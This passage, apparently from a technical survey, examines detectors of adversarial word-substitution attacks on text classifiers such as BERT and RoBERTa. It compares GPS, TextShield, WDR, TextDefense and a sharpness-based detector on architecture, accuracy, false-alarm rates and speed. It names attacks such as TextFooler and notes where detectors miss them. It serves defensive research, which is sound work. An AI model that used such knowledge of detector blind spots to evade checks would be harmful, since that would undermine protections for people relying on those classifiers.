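The training mean and standard deviation are computed from one victim model's scores. If a new model's embeddings move twice as far whenever GPS hides a word, a typical benign word has a sensitivity of 0.028 and a normalised score of 2, the same score as the attacker's word in the example. The detector may then flag most benign text.

Tuck and Verma trained detectors on one victim model and tested them on another. F1 fell from 88.6% to 82.7% when a detector was moved from RoBERTa to DeBERTa, a somewhat larger model, and rose from 85.2% to 88.0% in the other direction. They attribute the asymmetry to DeBERTa's larger capacity and different attention mechanism. A difference in the scale of the scores could also contribute, but this is hard to tell because they report sensitivities only as averages over both models.

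An operator can recalculate the mean and standard deviation on benign texts from the new victim without labelling any attacks. The original statistics should then also come from benign texts. A balanced training set would have a mean sensitivity of about 0.021, halfway between the benign mean of 0.014 and the adversarial mean of 0.028. Switching from that mean to a benign one would raise every normalised score and cause more false alarms.

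### Checks before training

- Print the trace of one short edited text and confirm that each score is next to the right word. Splitting the text differently from the victim's tokeniser can shift the whole column.
- Confirm that the detector and the victim model cut long texts at the same place.
- Calculate the normalisation statistics from measured scores in the training set only, and reuse them unchanged on validation and test texts.
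- Look at the unmeasured rows after normalising. They should all be 0 in the score channels and in the mask channel.
- Run the same text alone and in a batch with a much longer one. Apart from rounding, the detector's output should not change.
- Compare the average sensitivity of benign and adversarial traces before and after normalising. If the difference has disappeared, the scaling has removed it.
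- Train the length-only control and report its accuracy next to the detector's.

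## Choosing and training the classifier

A detector can process a trace in word order or treat it as a fixed list of numbers, ignoring the sequence. GPS and TextShield process it in order with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network. WDR and the Shapley-value detector use ordinary classifiers such as decision trees. TextDefense, the simplest detector here, compares a single number with a threshold. The simpler methods do well enough that the order of the scores may not matter.

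### How an LSTM reads a trace

A basic recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and recomputes the whole list at every word. Information from early words therefore tends to fade quickly. An LSTM adds a second list, the *cell state*, which it updates by scaling the old values and adding new ones, so a value can survive for many words.

Let xₜ be the input for word t, hₜ the hidden state and cₜ the cell state. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets the matrices W and U and the constants b.

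| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | How much of the old memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | How much new content to store |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | How much of the memory to show |
| New content | gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | What the current word could add |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | The updated memory |
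| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | The output for this word |

An LSTM whose memory is a single number can detect sensitive words. In this example, invented weights give a forget gate f = 0.95, an input gate i = σ(4x − 4) and a candidate value g = tanh(x), where x is a word's normalised sensitivity. The sensitivities for "The film was severely terrible" are 0, −0.57, 0, −0.29 and 2.0. For the first four words, the input gate stays below 0.02 and the memory stays within 0.003 of zero. At "terrible", the input gate rises to 0.98 and the memory to 0.94.

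The LSTM's memory still fades. If another 100 words with a sensitivity of 0 followed, the 0.94 would shrink to 0.006, or to 0.34 with a forget gate of 0.99. A classifier that uses only the LSTM's final state can therefore miss an edit near the start of a long review unless training pushes the forget gate very close to 1.

A BiLSTM runs a second LSTM from the last word to the first and joins the two hidden states at each word. With the same invented weights, the forward memory at "film" is about zero, but the backward memory is 0.81 because the backward LSTM has already processed the score for "terrible". The detector can then use that much larger score when it processes the one for "film". The backward LSTM also reads the words near the start last, so they are fewer steps from its final state.

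This advantage is clearest in tasks that label each word separately. A detector instead assigns one label to the whole text, and a forward LSTM has processed every score by the last word. Tuck and Verma chose a BiLSTM because it captures dependencies along the sequence, accepts texts of any length and needs few parameters. They don't report results for a one-way version.

### The GPS network

The network in GPS has four stages:

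1. A linear layer turns the four channels for each word into 64 numbers. *Layer normalisation* rescales those 64 numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. A GELU function follows.
2. Two BiLSTM layers read the result, with 64 numbers in each direction, so every word ends up with 128. During training, *dropout* sets a random 30% of the numbers passing between the two layers to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them.
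3. Attention, max pooling and average pooling each reduce the sequence to 128 numbers, and the network joins the three results into a list of 384.
4. A classification head reduces the 384 numbers to 64, applies GELU and dropout again, and produces one logit for "benign" and one for "adversarial".

Tuck and Verma give a total of 257,154 parameters but no breakdown, and they don't state the width of the first stage or of the classification head. Four input channels and a width of 64 reproduce the total exactly:

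| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Projection and layer normalisation | (4 × 64 + 64) + 2 × 64 | 448 |
| First BiLSTM layer | 2 × 4 × (64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 2 × 64) | 66,560 |
| Second BiLSTM layer | 2 × 4 × (128 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 2 × 64) | 99,328 |
| Two-head attention | 4 × (128 × 128 + 128) | 66,048 |
| Classification head | (384 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 2 + 2) | 24,770 |
| Total | | 257,154 |

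In the BiLSTM rows, the 2 stands for the two directions and the 4 for the three gates and the new content. The two BiLSTM layers have 165,888 parameters, almost two-thirds of the total. Like the PyTorch library, the calculation uses two sets of constants for each gate, although the equations need only one. With one set, the total would be 1,024 lower.

Anyone rebuilding GPS can use this match to check the number of input channels. Each channel adds 64 parameters, so a total of 257,090 means one channel is missing. A one-way network of the same width would have only 96,130 parameters, because the attention and the classification head would shrink as well. A fair test of whether reading in both directions helps should therefore widen the one-way network until the two networks have similar parameter counts.

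The count also clarifies the attention step. Each word's 128 numbers produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, and each of the two heads works with 64 of them. Within a head, the weight that word i gives to word j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / 8)

where 8 is the square root of 64 and m runs over the unmasked words. The head then averages the values with these weights. This gives one result per word, but Tuck and Verma describe a single vector for the whole text. The 66,048 parameters cover the queries, keys, values and an output layer, with none left for a learned summary. The network probably just averages the results over the words.

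Layer normalisation keeps some information about the size of the scores. The linear layer computes its 64 numbers from the two scores, the mask channel and its own constants. Doubling both scores leaves the mask and constants unchanged, so the 64 numbers don't all double and the normalisation doesn't fully cancel the change. These fixed values matter less as the scores grow, so going from 20 to 40 changes the output much less than going from 1 to 2. This probably makes the detector more tolerant of extreme gradient scores.

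### Training settings

Tuck and Verma train with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter and shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They use a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 32 traces. Training runs for at most 40 epochs (passes through the data) and stops early if F1 on the validation texts has not improved for five epochs. They don't name the loss function, but cross-entropy is the usual choice for two logits.

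Setting aside the validation texts leaves 4,000 or 4,500 traces for training, depending on which of the paper's two validation shares is correct. The network has about 60 parameters per training text, enough to memorise many of the texts. Dropout and early stopping limit this memorisation. With 4,500 traces, an epoch has 141 batches, so the longest run makes 5,640 updates.

Early stopping relies on a noisy measurement. If a detector's true accuracy is 88%, its measured accuracy on 500 validation texts has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. The best validation score from 40 epochs will be partly due to luck, so it overstates the detector's quality. Only the untouched test set gives a fair figure. Training several times from different random starting weights would also show how much of a small gain is due to chance.

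### TextShield's four LSTMs

TextShield feeds each of its four gradient-based scores to a separate LSTM. Shen and colleagues give two different descriptions of how the LSTMs' outputs are combined. In the main text, each LSTM predicts whether the input is adversarial or benign, and a linear layer combines the four predictions in a weighted vote. In the appendix, each LSTM instead passes on its 128-dimensional hidden state, and a small network with a hidden layer of 64 units makes the final prediction.

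The appendix version is more plausible because it says the LSTMs and the combiner train together. A hard yes-or-no prediction gives no useful gradient for training, so the LSTMs must pass on continuous values. But the appendix gives the combiner's input as 128 numbers, while four joined states would give 512. Either the paper states the wrong width, or the system adds or averages the states instead of joining them.

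TextShield's detector would have about 303,000 parameters, close to GPS in size, if it takes 512 inputs with two scores per token, as the appendix describes for a two-label dataset. Shen and colleagues train it with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0005 and keep the version that does best on the development set. They report that this takes around an hour on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

On AG News, they removed the four scores one at a time and also tested a version with none of them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the whole defence, including the corrector, lost against each attack.

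| Removed LSTM | TextFooler | PWWS | Genetic | IGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| LRP | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 7.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| All four | 34.8 | 29.6 | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Removing all four lowers accuracy by 35.4 points on average, but the four separate losses add up to only 21.6 points. The scores therefore overlap, and the others partly make up for a missing one. The last row is hard to interpret because subtracting its losses from TextShield's main results leaves accuracies of 46.5% to 58.2%, which are 5 to 22 points above the victim model with no defence. Some correction must still happen without a detector, and the paper doesn't explain how.

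Shen and colleagues conclude that the four LSTMs complement one another, but they don't compare them with a single LSTM that takes all four scores for each word as input. A single LSTM could more easily detect when the same word stands out under every score, because separate LSTMs each compress the whole text before their outputs are combined. GPS gives its network both scores for each word together.

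### Decision trees and other simple classifiers

Mosca and colleagues trained six classifiers on sorted WDR scores. The examples came from PWWS attacks on DistilBERT using IMDB reviews, with 3,000 texts for training and 1,360 for testing. XGBoost, AdaBoost and LightGBM all use *boosting*, which builds small models, usually decision trees, one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The perceptron is a simple neural network.

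| Classifier | F1 | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.4 | 95.2% | 10% |
| LightGBM | 92.0 | 93.7% | 10% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0 | 94.8% | 11% |
| AdaBoost | 91.8 | 96.0% | 12% |
| Random forest | 91.5 | 93.7% | 11% |
| Perceptron | 90.4 | 88.1% | 7% |

The false-positive rates in the last column are estimates based on F1 and recall. Mosca and colleagues average F1 over the two classes, and on a balanced test set this average is close to accuracy, which together with recall determines the false-positive rate. The perceptron misses three times as many attacks as AdaBoost but raises far fewer false alarms, so much of the difference in recall may come from the classifiers' different decision thresholds. The F1 scores have a margin of error of about ±1.4 points, so the first five are practically equal.

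Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost, with 29 trees of depth 3 and a learning rate of 0.34. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven yes-or-no tests and eight output values, so the entire detector has at most 203 tests and 232 output values, compared with 257,154 parameters in GPS. The detector can be this small because sorting always puts the most revealing scores first.

The classifier mattered more in the Shapley-value study. Huber and colleagues compared a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine, mostly with default settings. The neural network has layers of 400 units and trained for ten epochs. These are the F1 scores:

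| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SST-2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Yelp | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

On IMDB, the nine-point gap between the neural network and the random forest is well beyond what chance would produce on a test set of about 716 texts. The Yelp gap is similar but less certain. One likely explanation is that these traces keep the scores in text order, and each tree in the forest checks one position at a time, while a neural network can add up evidence from many positions at once. AG News has shorter texts and a far larger training set, which would help the forest.

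The linear support vector machine scored an F1 of 0.67 on AG News, no better than a detector that flags every text. This may be because edited texts lie between groups of unedited ones, where a single linear boundary cannot isolate them. On IMDB, which has two labels, the Shapley values for a review add up to the victim's confidence in "positive" minus its average of about 0.48. The total is near 0.5 for a confidently positive review, near −0.5 for a confidently negative one, and near zero for an edited review that has barely crossed the decision boundary. No single cut-off separates the edited reviews from both other groups. AG News has four topics, so its edited items would lie between four groups instead of two.

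If this explanation is right, the non-linear classifiers may succeed partly by recognising low confidence, which isn't specific to edited text. It also suggests that a linear classifier could do better with GPS scores. Sensitivity is never negative and is usually higher in adversarial text, so a single cut-off makes sense. Tuck and Verma say their features can go into any classifier, including a linear one, but they test only the BiLSTM.

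### TextDefense

*TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from TextShield's, reduces the whole text to one number. It starts from the observation that many words in an adversarial text have high importance, including words unrelated to the task. In a benign text, either no single word matters much or a few relevant words do.

Let F(x) be the victim's confidence in its predicted label. The importance of word i is the drop in that confidence when TextDefense deletes the word:

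sᵢ = F(x) − F(x without word i)

The detector then computes

H = −Σᵢ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|

and flags the text if H is above a threshold. Words with a score of 0 contribute nothing. The absolute values are necessary because some scores are negative.

H rises when importance is spread over many words. Suppose a text has ten words. If one word scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, H is 0.35 with natural logarithms. If all ten score 0.05, the total is still 0.5, but H is 1.50.

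The paper calls H an entropy, but entropy is defined for numbers that add up to 1, and these scores don't. Leaving them unscaled is sensible, because scaling could make a very stable text look extremely suspicious. If each of 100 words has a score of 0.0001, H is only 0.09. Dividing the scores by their total first would raise H to 4.6, the highest entropy possible for 100 words.

H can also stay low when an attacker changes one word and the prediction depends on that word alone. A single word's contribution to the formula peaks at a score of 0.37 and then falls, so a word with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.09, less than a word with a score of 0.05. WDR would flag the same text easily, because deleting the changed word restores the original label. How often H stays low depends on how much of the remaining text the edit makes fragile.

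Shen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a small sample. For their main tests, they used 100 adversarial texts and the originals. With BERT as the victim model, the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.95 and 0.98 on Amazon and Yelp reviews and between 0.84 and 0.93 on tweets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. On Amazon reviews, a threshold of 0.06 caught 96% of adversarial texts and wrongly flagged 12% of benign ones.

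Anyone reproducing the method should set a new threshold instead of copying 0.06. In the printed formula, a single word with a score of 0.02 already gives an H of 0.08, so many ordinary reviews would exceed that threshold. The code may average over the words instead of adding them up. The printed sum also tends to grow with text length, so an average would be safer for inputs that vary a lot in length.

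### Does the order carry information?

There are reasons to expect that word order helps the classifier. A swapped adjective may have different scores next to an intensifier, as "terrible" does after "severely". Reviewers often put their verdict at the beginning or end, so a highly influential word in the middle of a plot summary could be more suspicious than one with the same score in the last sentence. A recurrent network can also detect a word whose scores differ from those of its neighbours.

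Results from simpler detectors suggest that much of the signal doesn't depend on the order of the words' scores. A sorted WDR list and TextDefense's H stay the same when the scores are reordered, and both work well on long reviews. TextShield reports better results than WDR in most settings, but that comparison can't show whether order helps, because the two use different scores and different classifiers.

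The Shapley-value detectors are an intermediate case. They use the position of each score but not which positions are adjacent, so rearranging the 100 positions in the same way for every text would leave a support vector machine's results unchanged. The good results of these detectors show that a detector doesn't need information about adjacency to work well, though it may still need information about position.

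A direct test would shuffle the traces, retrain the detector and compare the results. Neither Tuck and Verma nor the TextShield paper reports one. For GPS, it could work as follows:

1. Train the BiLSTM on the original traces.
2. Make a second version of every trace in which the measured words exchange scores at random. Move each word's sensitivity and importance together, and leave the mask channel as it is. This destroys the link between a score and its place but keeps the spacing of the measured words.
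3. Make a third version that shuffles whole rows, including the mask values. This destroys the spacing too.
4. Retrain the network from scratch on each shuffled version, with the same texts, settings and random starting weights, and test it on traces shuffled in the same way.
5. Repeat with several sets of starting weights and compare the verdicts text by text.

The position channel must stay in place during the shuffle. If it moved with the scores, every row would still carry its original position, and the network could recover the order. Each text also needs its own random arrangement, because the network could learn one shared by all texts. Keeping that arrangement fixed throughout training makes the comparison fairer, since reshuffling every epoch would give the detector variety that the original traces lack.

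Retraining on shuffled traces is essential, since a network trained on ordered traces may fail on shuffled ones just because they are unfamiliar, even if a retrained network would do equally well.

The test could detect small effects. If the ordered and shuffled detectors disagree on 6% of texts, a comparison on 1,000 test texts has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Pooling all 18 GPS test sets would reduce it to about 0.4, or slightly more if some share source texts. If both shuffled versions stayed within that margin, there would be little reason to use a recurrent network to detect these attacks. If only the third version did worse, the spacing of influential words would matter more than which of them scored highest.

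The answer may vary by dataset. Twenty measured words cover nearly half of an average AG News item, and many of them are therefore next to each other. In an average IMDB review, the twenty words are about ten words apart, so the network has few neighbouring scores to compare.

### When a simpler classifier is enough

GPS scores suit simple classifiers. With K = 20, any text of at least 20 words gives exactly 20 pairs of scores. Sorting the pairs by sensitivity gives 40 ordered numbers, which boosted trees can use without padding or a mask. A logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, is even simpler and can be trained on the average and highest values of each score. Both should be standard baselines for a BiLSTM, and they take minutes to try once the scores are computed.

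The choice of classifier often depends on how much labelled data is available. With about a hundred adversarial texts, a threshold on one number is the only safe choice among these designs, because a network with a quarter of a million parameters would memorise the texts. With about 3,000 texts, boosted trees are a well-tested option for word-level attacks. With 4,000 or more traces, as in GPS, a BiLSTM is reasonable if it beats boosted trees on the same scores by more than the margin of error.

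The BiLSTM adds very little to the running time, so speed is not a good reason to avoid it. GPS runs RoBERTa 21 times for each text, and RoBERTa has 125 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the GPS network. A simpler model's failures are easier to diagnose. An operator can read the rules in a small set of decision trees and see, for example, that the detector flags every review with one negative WDR score. When the victim model changes, resetting a threshold takes a small labelled sample, while retraining the BiLSTM may require thousands of new attacks.

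## Measuring accuracy, false alarms and cost

Tuck and Verma trained and tested GPS on the same kind of attack in each of their 18 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model, so the results apply only to kinds of attack used in training. Under the same conditions, they also tested their own version of TextShield and the detector from *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), which measures how abruptly the victim model's loss can rise near a text.

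### Accuracy on familiar attacks

The first three rows below average detection accuracy over six configurations each.

| Attack | GPS, gradient | GPS, random words | TextShield rerun | Sharpness rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 83.4% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| All 18 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 84.2% | 85.7% |

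Gradient selection beats random selection by 11 points, although part of the gain may come from the importance scores, which the random version lacks.

The paper's headline figure of over 85% is correct as an average, but five of the 18 configurations fall below 85%, all with BERT-Attack. The lowest result is 75.5%, for IMDB reviews with DeBERTa as the victim model.

GPS trails another detector in all six BERT-Attack configurations. The sharpness detector is best in the four on IMDB and Yelp, by 2.8 to 7.4 points, and TextShield is best in the two on AG News, by one text in 1,000. Against TextFooler, GPS outperforms both rivals in three configurations, ties with TextShield in one and trails in two. Against DeepWordBug's misspellings, GPS is best in all six.

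GPS's overall lead over the sharpness detector comes almost entirely from misspellings. On the 12 word-level configurations, GPS averages 86.3% and the sharpness detector 86.0%. On misspelled IMDB reviews, both rival detectors scored between 77.5% and 85.9%, while GPS reached about 93% even with random words. This comparison is slightly unfair because both rivals were designed for word swaps. An operator who already runs a spell checker has less reason to prefer GPS.

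### How the sharpness detector works

The sharpness detector uses neither word scores nor a trained classifier. Like GPS, it relies on adversarial texts being unstable, but it moves all the word embeddings at once, by small amounts, and searches for the movement that damages the prediction most. Let x₀ be the text's embeddings, y* the predicted label and ℓ the loss, which is low when the victim model is confident in y*. The score is

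S(x₀) = max ℓ(x, y*) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where ε limits how far the embeddings can move.

Suppose the victim model is 99% confident about a benign text, and the worst movement lowers this to 97%. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03. For an adversarial text that starts at 60% and falls to 20%, it rises from 0.51 to 1.61. Zheng and colleagues describe sharpness as the increase in loss, but their formula gives the highest loss, which includes the starting value. If the code follows the formula, a text with low confidence has a higher score before anything moves, and the detector may use the same shortcut as one that uses loss gradients.

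The search takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. With steps of a fixed size, some texts get much closer to their maximum than others, which makes their scores hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore track the *Frank-Wolfe gap*,

g(xᵏ) = max (x − xᵏ) · ∇ℓ(xᵏ, y*) over the same x

which uses the slope at the current point xᵏ to estimate how much further the loss could rise. As the gap falls towards a preset value g_min, the step size shrinks from its initial value η₀:

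ηₖ = max{0, η₀ · (g(xᵏ) − g_min) / (g(x⁰) − g_min)}

The paper has "min" where this formula has "max". With "min", the first step would be zero, so the search would never change the original text.

Against BERT-Attack, with BERT as the victim model, removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 87.6% on AG News and from 90.5% to 80.6% on IMDB. A reimplementation that gets the step size wrong could therefore lose nine or ten points.

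### Why published scores disagree

Zheng and colleagues report 94.1% accuracy against BERT-Attack on AG News with RoBERTa as the victim model. Tuck and Verma reran the same detector and got 83.7%. On IMDB, the rerun scored higher than the original paper, at 87.3% compared with 81.3%.

The figures differ partly because Zheng and colleagues report the highest accuracy over all possible thresholds, and an operator can only find the best threshold in hindsight. This can inflate their figures but can't explain why their IMDB figure is lower. Separately trained victim models and different versions of the attack probably also contribute. Tuck and Verma used a version of BERT-Attack that swaps whole words, while Zheng and colleagues used the default settings of the TextAttack toolkit.

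TextShield has a similar gap. In their own tests with BERT as the victim, Shen and colleagues report F1 scores from 89.9% to 97.5% over 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Both papers tested TextFooler on the same three datasets:

| Dataset | F1 in the TextShield paper (BERT) | Accuracy in the rerun (RoBERTa / DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 89.3% / 88.3% |
| IMDB | 96.6% | 87.0% / 75.6% |
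| Yelp | 97.5% | 84.9% / 91.7% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the victim models and the measures differ, although F1 and accuracy are usually close on balanced data. Tuck and Verma also had no official code, so they rebuilt TextShield from a paper that describes parts of the detector in two different ways. The training data differ too, but that makes the gap more puzzling, because Shen and colleagues excluded the attack under test from training, which should have made their test harder. Tuck and Verma's rerun is reasonable evidence that GPS beats their version of TextShield, but we can infer little from it about how good the original was.

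The evidence for TextShield's lead over older detectors has weaknesses. Shen and colleagues copied the WDR and FGWS scores from earlier papers instead of running those detectors on their own texts. The FGWS results for TextFooler are identical on AG News and IMDB (an F1 of 86.0% and a recall of 77.6% on both), which looks like a copying error. The paper reports an average F1 gain of 3.74%, but the gain over the best older detector, calculated from its table, is about 3.0 points.

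Scores from different papers can differ by far more than the detectors themselves do. The clearest example is RDE, the detector that Yoo and colleagues released with their benchmark. Zheng and colleagues report an AUC of 67.0% for RDE on AG News, with BERT as the victim and the strict variant of TextFooler as the attack, while Zhu and colleagues report 95.4%. The most likely explanation is that one test included failed attacks, which are common with this variant and much harder to detect.

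### The margin of error

Even within one paper, small differences mean little. If a detector classifies a share p of n test texts correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a test set of 1,000 texts, the 95% margin of error is 2.0 points either way at GPS's average accuracy of 88.5%, 2.7 points at 75.5%, and 1.1 points at 96.8%, the highest GPS score.

Comparing two detectors on the same texts requires a different calculation, because they succeed and fail on many of the same ones. Only the texts on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of 1,000 texts, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about two points. The sharpness detector's 7.4-point lead against BERT-Attack on Yelp with RoBERTa is therefore convincing, its 2.8-point lead on IMDB with RoBERTa is borderline, and TextShield's leads of a single text are effectively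 ties.

Averaging over all 18 test sets reduces the margin of error for GPS's accuracy to about half a point. That margin accounts for chance in which texts ended up in the test sets but not for chance in the starting weights, and Tuck and Verma don't report repeated runs. Shen and colleagues give margins of 0.3 to 1.5 points for TextShield's F1 scores, probably from repeated runs, so a difference of around a point between recurrent detectors shouldn't be used to decide which is better.

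False-positive rates are less precise than accuracy because they are measured on only the benign half of the test set. A measured rate of 10% on 500 benign texts has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

### When attacks are rare

Most real streams of reviews or messages probably contain far fewer attacks than these balanced test sets, which lowers precision. If a share π of the texts is adversarial, the detector's recall is R and its false-positive rate is F, then

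precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The GPS variant that uses integrated gradients with 100 steps had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.77 in Tuck and Verma's balanced test. With π = 0.5, the formula gives a false alarm rate of F = 0.92 × (1/0.77 − 1), or about 27%.

Suppose that one text in 100 is adversarial. Among 10,000 texts, the detector catches 92 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags about 2,700 of the 9,900 benign texts, so about 3% of its flags are correct. A moderator who spends a minute on each flag would need about 46 hours to find the 92 attacks.

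The table repeats the calculation for two other detectors. The middle column uses RTD-Guard's result against TextFooler on AG News, and the last column describes a hypothetical detector that misses more attacks but rarely flags benign text.

| Share of texts that are adversarial | GPS variant (R = 92%, F = 27%) | RTD-Guard (R = 97.5%, F = 10%) | Invented (R = 80%, F = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 91% | 99% |
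| 10% | 27% | 52% | 90% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 7% |

The hypothetical detector would have an accuracy of 89.5% on a balanced test set, the second highest of the three, but by far the highest precision when attacks are rare. If 1% of texts are adversarial, the false-positive rate must be at most R/99, where R is the recall, for at least half of the flags to be correct. For a recall of 92%, that limit is about 0.9%.

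Accuracy isn't a useful measure when so few texts are adversarial. If 1% of texts are adversarial, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate but catches no attacks, while the GPS variant is about 73% accurate. An operator therefore needs to know recall and the false-positive rate separately. Tuck and Verma report only accuracy for the 18 main GPS results, so readers can't tell how many of each detector's errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms.

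### Setting a threshold

GPS normally flags a text when its "adversarial" logit is higher than its "benign" one, which amounts to a threshold of zero on the difference between them. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and recall, and requires no retraining. To aim for a false-positive rate of 1%:

1. Collect 10,000 benign texts from the stream that the detector will monitor, excluding anything from its training data. Keep the texts that the victim model misclassifies, since the detector will meet those too.
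2. Run the detector on all of them and sort the logit differences from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold at the 101st value and flag only texts that score above it. Barring ties, 100 of the 10,000 benign texts exceed it.
4. Measure recall at this threshold on a separate set of adversarial texts.

The first three steps need no adversarial examples, so an operator can repeat them whenever the topics or writing style in the stream change. However, they need plenty of benign text. With only 500 texts, five determine a 1% threshold, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. With 10,000 texts, that range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

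The benign sample must also be reasonably free of attacks. If 1% of the collected texts are unnoticed attacks, they may account for most of the 100 highest scores. The threshold would then be far too high, and the detector would raise few false alarms but miss many attacks.

Another method starts from the detector's probabilities. A detector trained on balanced data learns probabilities that assume half of all texts are adversarial. If those probabilities are accurate for balanced data, an operator can correct them for a different share π:

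corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × π/(1 − π)

If a detector gives a text a 95% probability of being adversarial, the odds are 19 to 1. When 1% of texts are adversarial, correcting for that rate lowers the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. The detector has to output 99% before a flagged text is as likely to be adversarial as benign. Neural networks often give poorly calibrated probabilities, particularly near 0 and 1, so it is safer to set the threshold by counting how many benign texts the detector flags.

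Published tests rarely go as low as 1%. Zhu and colleagues measure recall at a false-positive rate of 10%. Zheng and colleagues do the reverse, setting the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of attacks and then measuring how many benign texts it passes. For the sharpness detector with BERT as the victim, the results imply these false-positive rates:

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
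|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 5.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| IMDB | 19.9% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| SST-2 | 31.7% | 29.6% | 16.4% |

On SST-2, the sharpness detector has an accuracy of 87.0% against TextFooler, but it flags almost 30% of benign passages when set to catch 95% of the attacks. FGWS, which looks for rare words, had a false-positive rate of 100% at that detection rate in every test. It probably gives the lowest possible score to many attacks without rare words, so any threshold low enough to catch 95% of attacks also flags every benign passage.

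### Running time

Zhu and colleagues provide the best comparison of speed. They timed several detectors on the same computer and the same 2,444 AG News items. Two of their baselines measure how unusual a text is. PPL uses the language model GPT-2 to calculate how improbable the wording is, and MLE fits a bell-shaped distribution to the victim model's internal features. The recall column shows the average over 12 combinations of dataset and attack, at a false-positive rate of 10%.

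| Detector | Average recall | Total seconds | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 35.3 | 14 |
| WDR | 95.8% | 384.1 | 157 |
| GradMask | 95.1% | 168.3 | 69 |
| RDE | 92.2% | 63.9 | 26 |
| FGWS | 77.1% | 78.3 | 32 |
| MLE | 64.3% | 40.6 | 17 |
| PPL | 35.4% | 123.1 | 50 |

The victim model alone takes 8.9 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per text. WDR takes as long as 43 runs of the victim model, as expected for news items of about 43 words. GradMask needs only two runs and one set of gradients but takes as long as 19 runs, so its implementation may be inefficient. Replacing RTD-Guard's large discriminator, which has 335 million parameters, with the smallest one, which has 14 million, would make it slightly faster still, at 28.8 seconds in total, but worsens detection somewhat.

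GPS isn't in this comparison, and Tuck and Verma's timings conflict. For BERT-Attack texts with RoBERTa as the victim, they report total times in the main text of 28 to 249 seconds for GPS (depending on the dataset and K), 51 to 86 seconds for the sharpness detector, and 111 to 233 seconds for TextShield. They write in an appendix that TextShield needs five to ten times as much computation as GPS. That could be true with K = 5, but not with K = 50, where the slowest GPS run took longer than the slowest TextShield run. The slowest sharpness detector run was also much faster than the slowest GPS run, so "competitive timing" is a fair description only for small values of K.

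The figure's caption doesn't give the number of texts these totals cover. The appendix on integrated gradients gives a better estimate of the time per text. Each extra integration step adds about 2.8 milliseconds, and everything else, including hiding the words, takes about 15 milliseconds. With a single plain gradient, GPS should therefore need roughly 17 milliseconds per AG News item at K = 20. This would make it about as fast as RTD-Guard and much faster than WDR, although the two teams may have used different hardware.

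At 17 milliseconds each, a million news items would take about five hours on one graphics card, compared with almost 44 hours at WDR's 157 milliseconds.

Shen and colleagues report that TextShield's detector takes about 60 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 30 for a run of BERT, using batches of eight texts on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The detector's time seems low, because it computes four kinds of gradient-based score, and integrated gradients alone usually need at least 20 gradient evaluations. Shen and colleagues may have used very few integration steps. Their total of 80 to 90 milliseconds for the whole system also seems to leave out the first run of BERT, unless the 60 milliseconds already include it.

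How long a user waits depends on both the total amount of computation and how much of it can run in parallel. Once GPS has selected the words to mask, the victim model can process all the masked copies in one batch, if memory allows. The sharpness detector has to run its gradient steps one at a time because each step starts where the previous one ended. Zheng and colleagues list the computation these repeated steps require as a limitation of their method.

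### Discarding, reviewing or correcting

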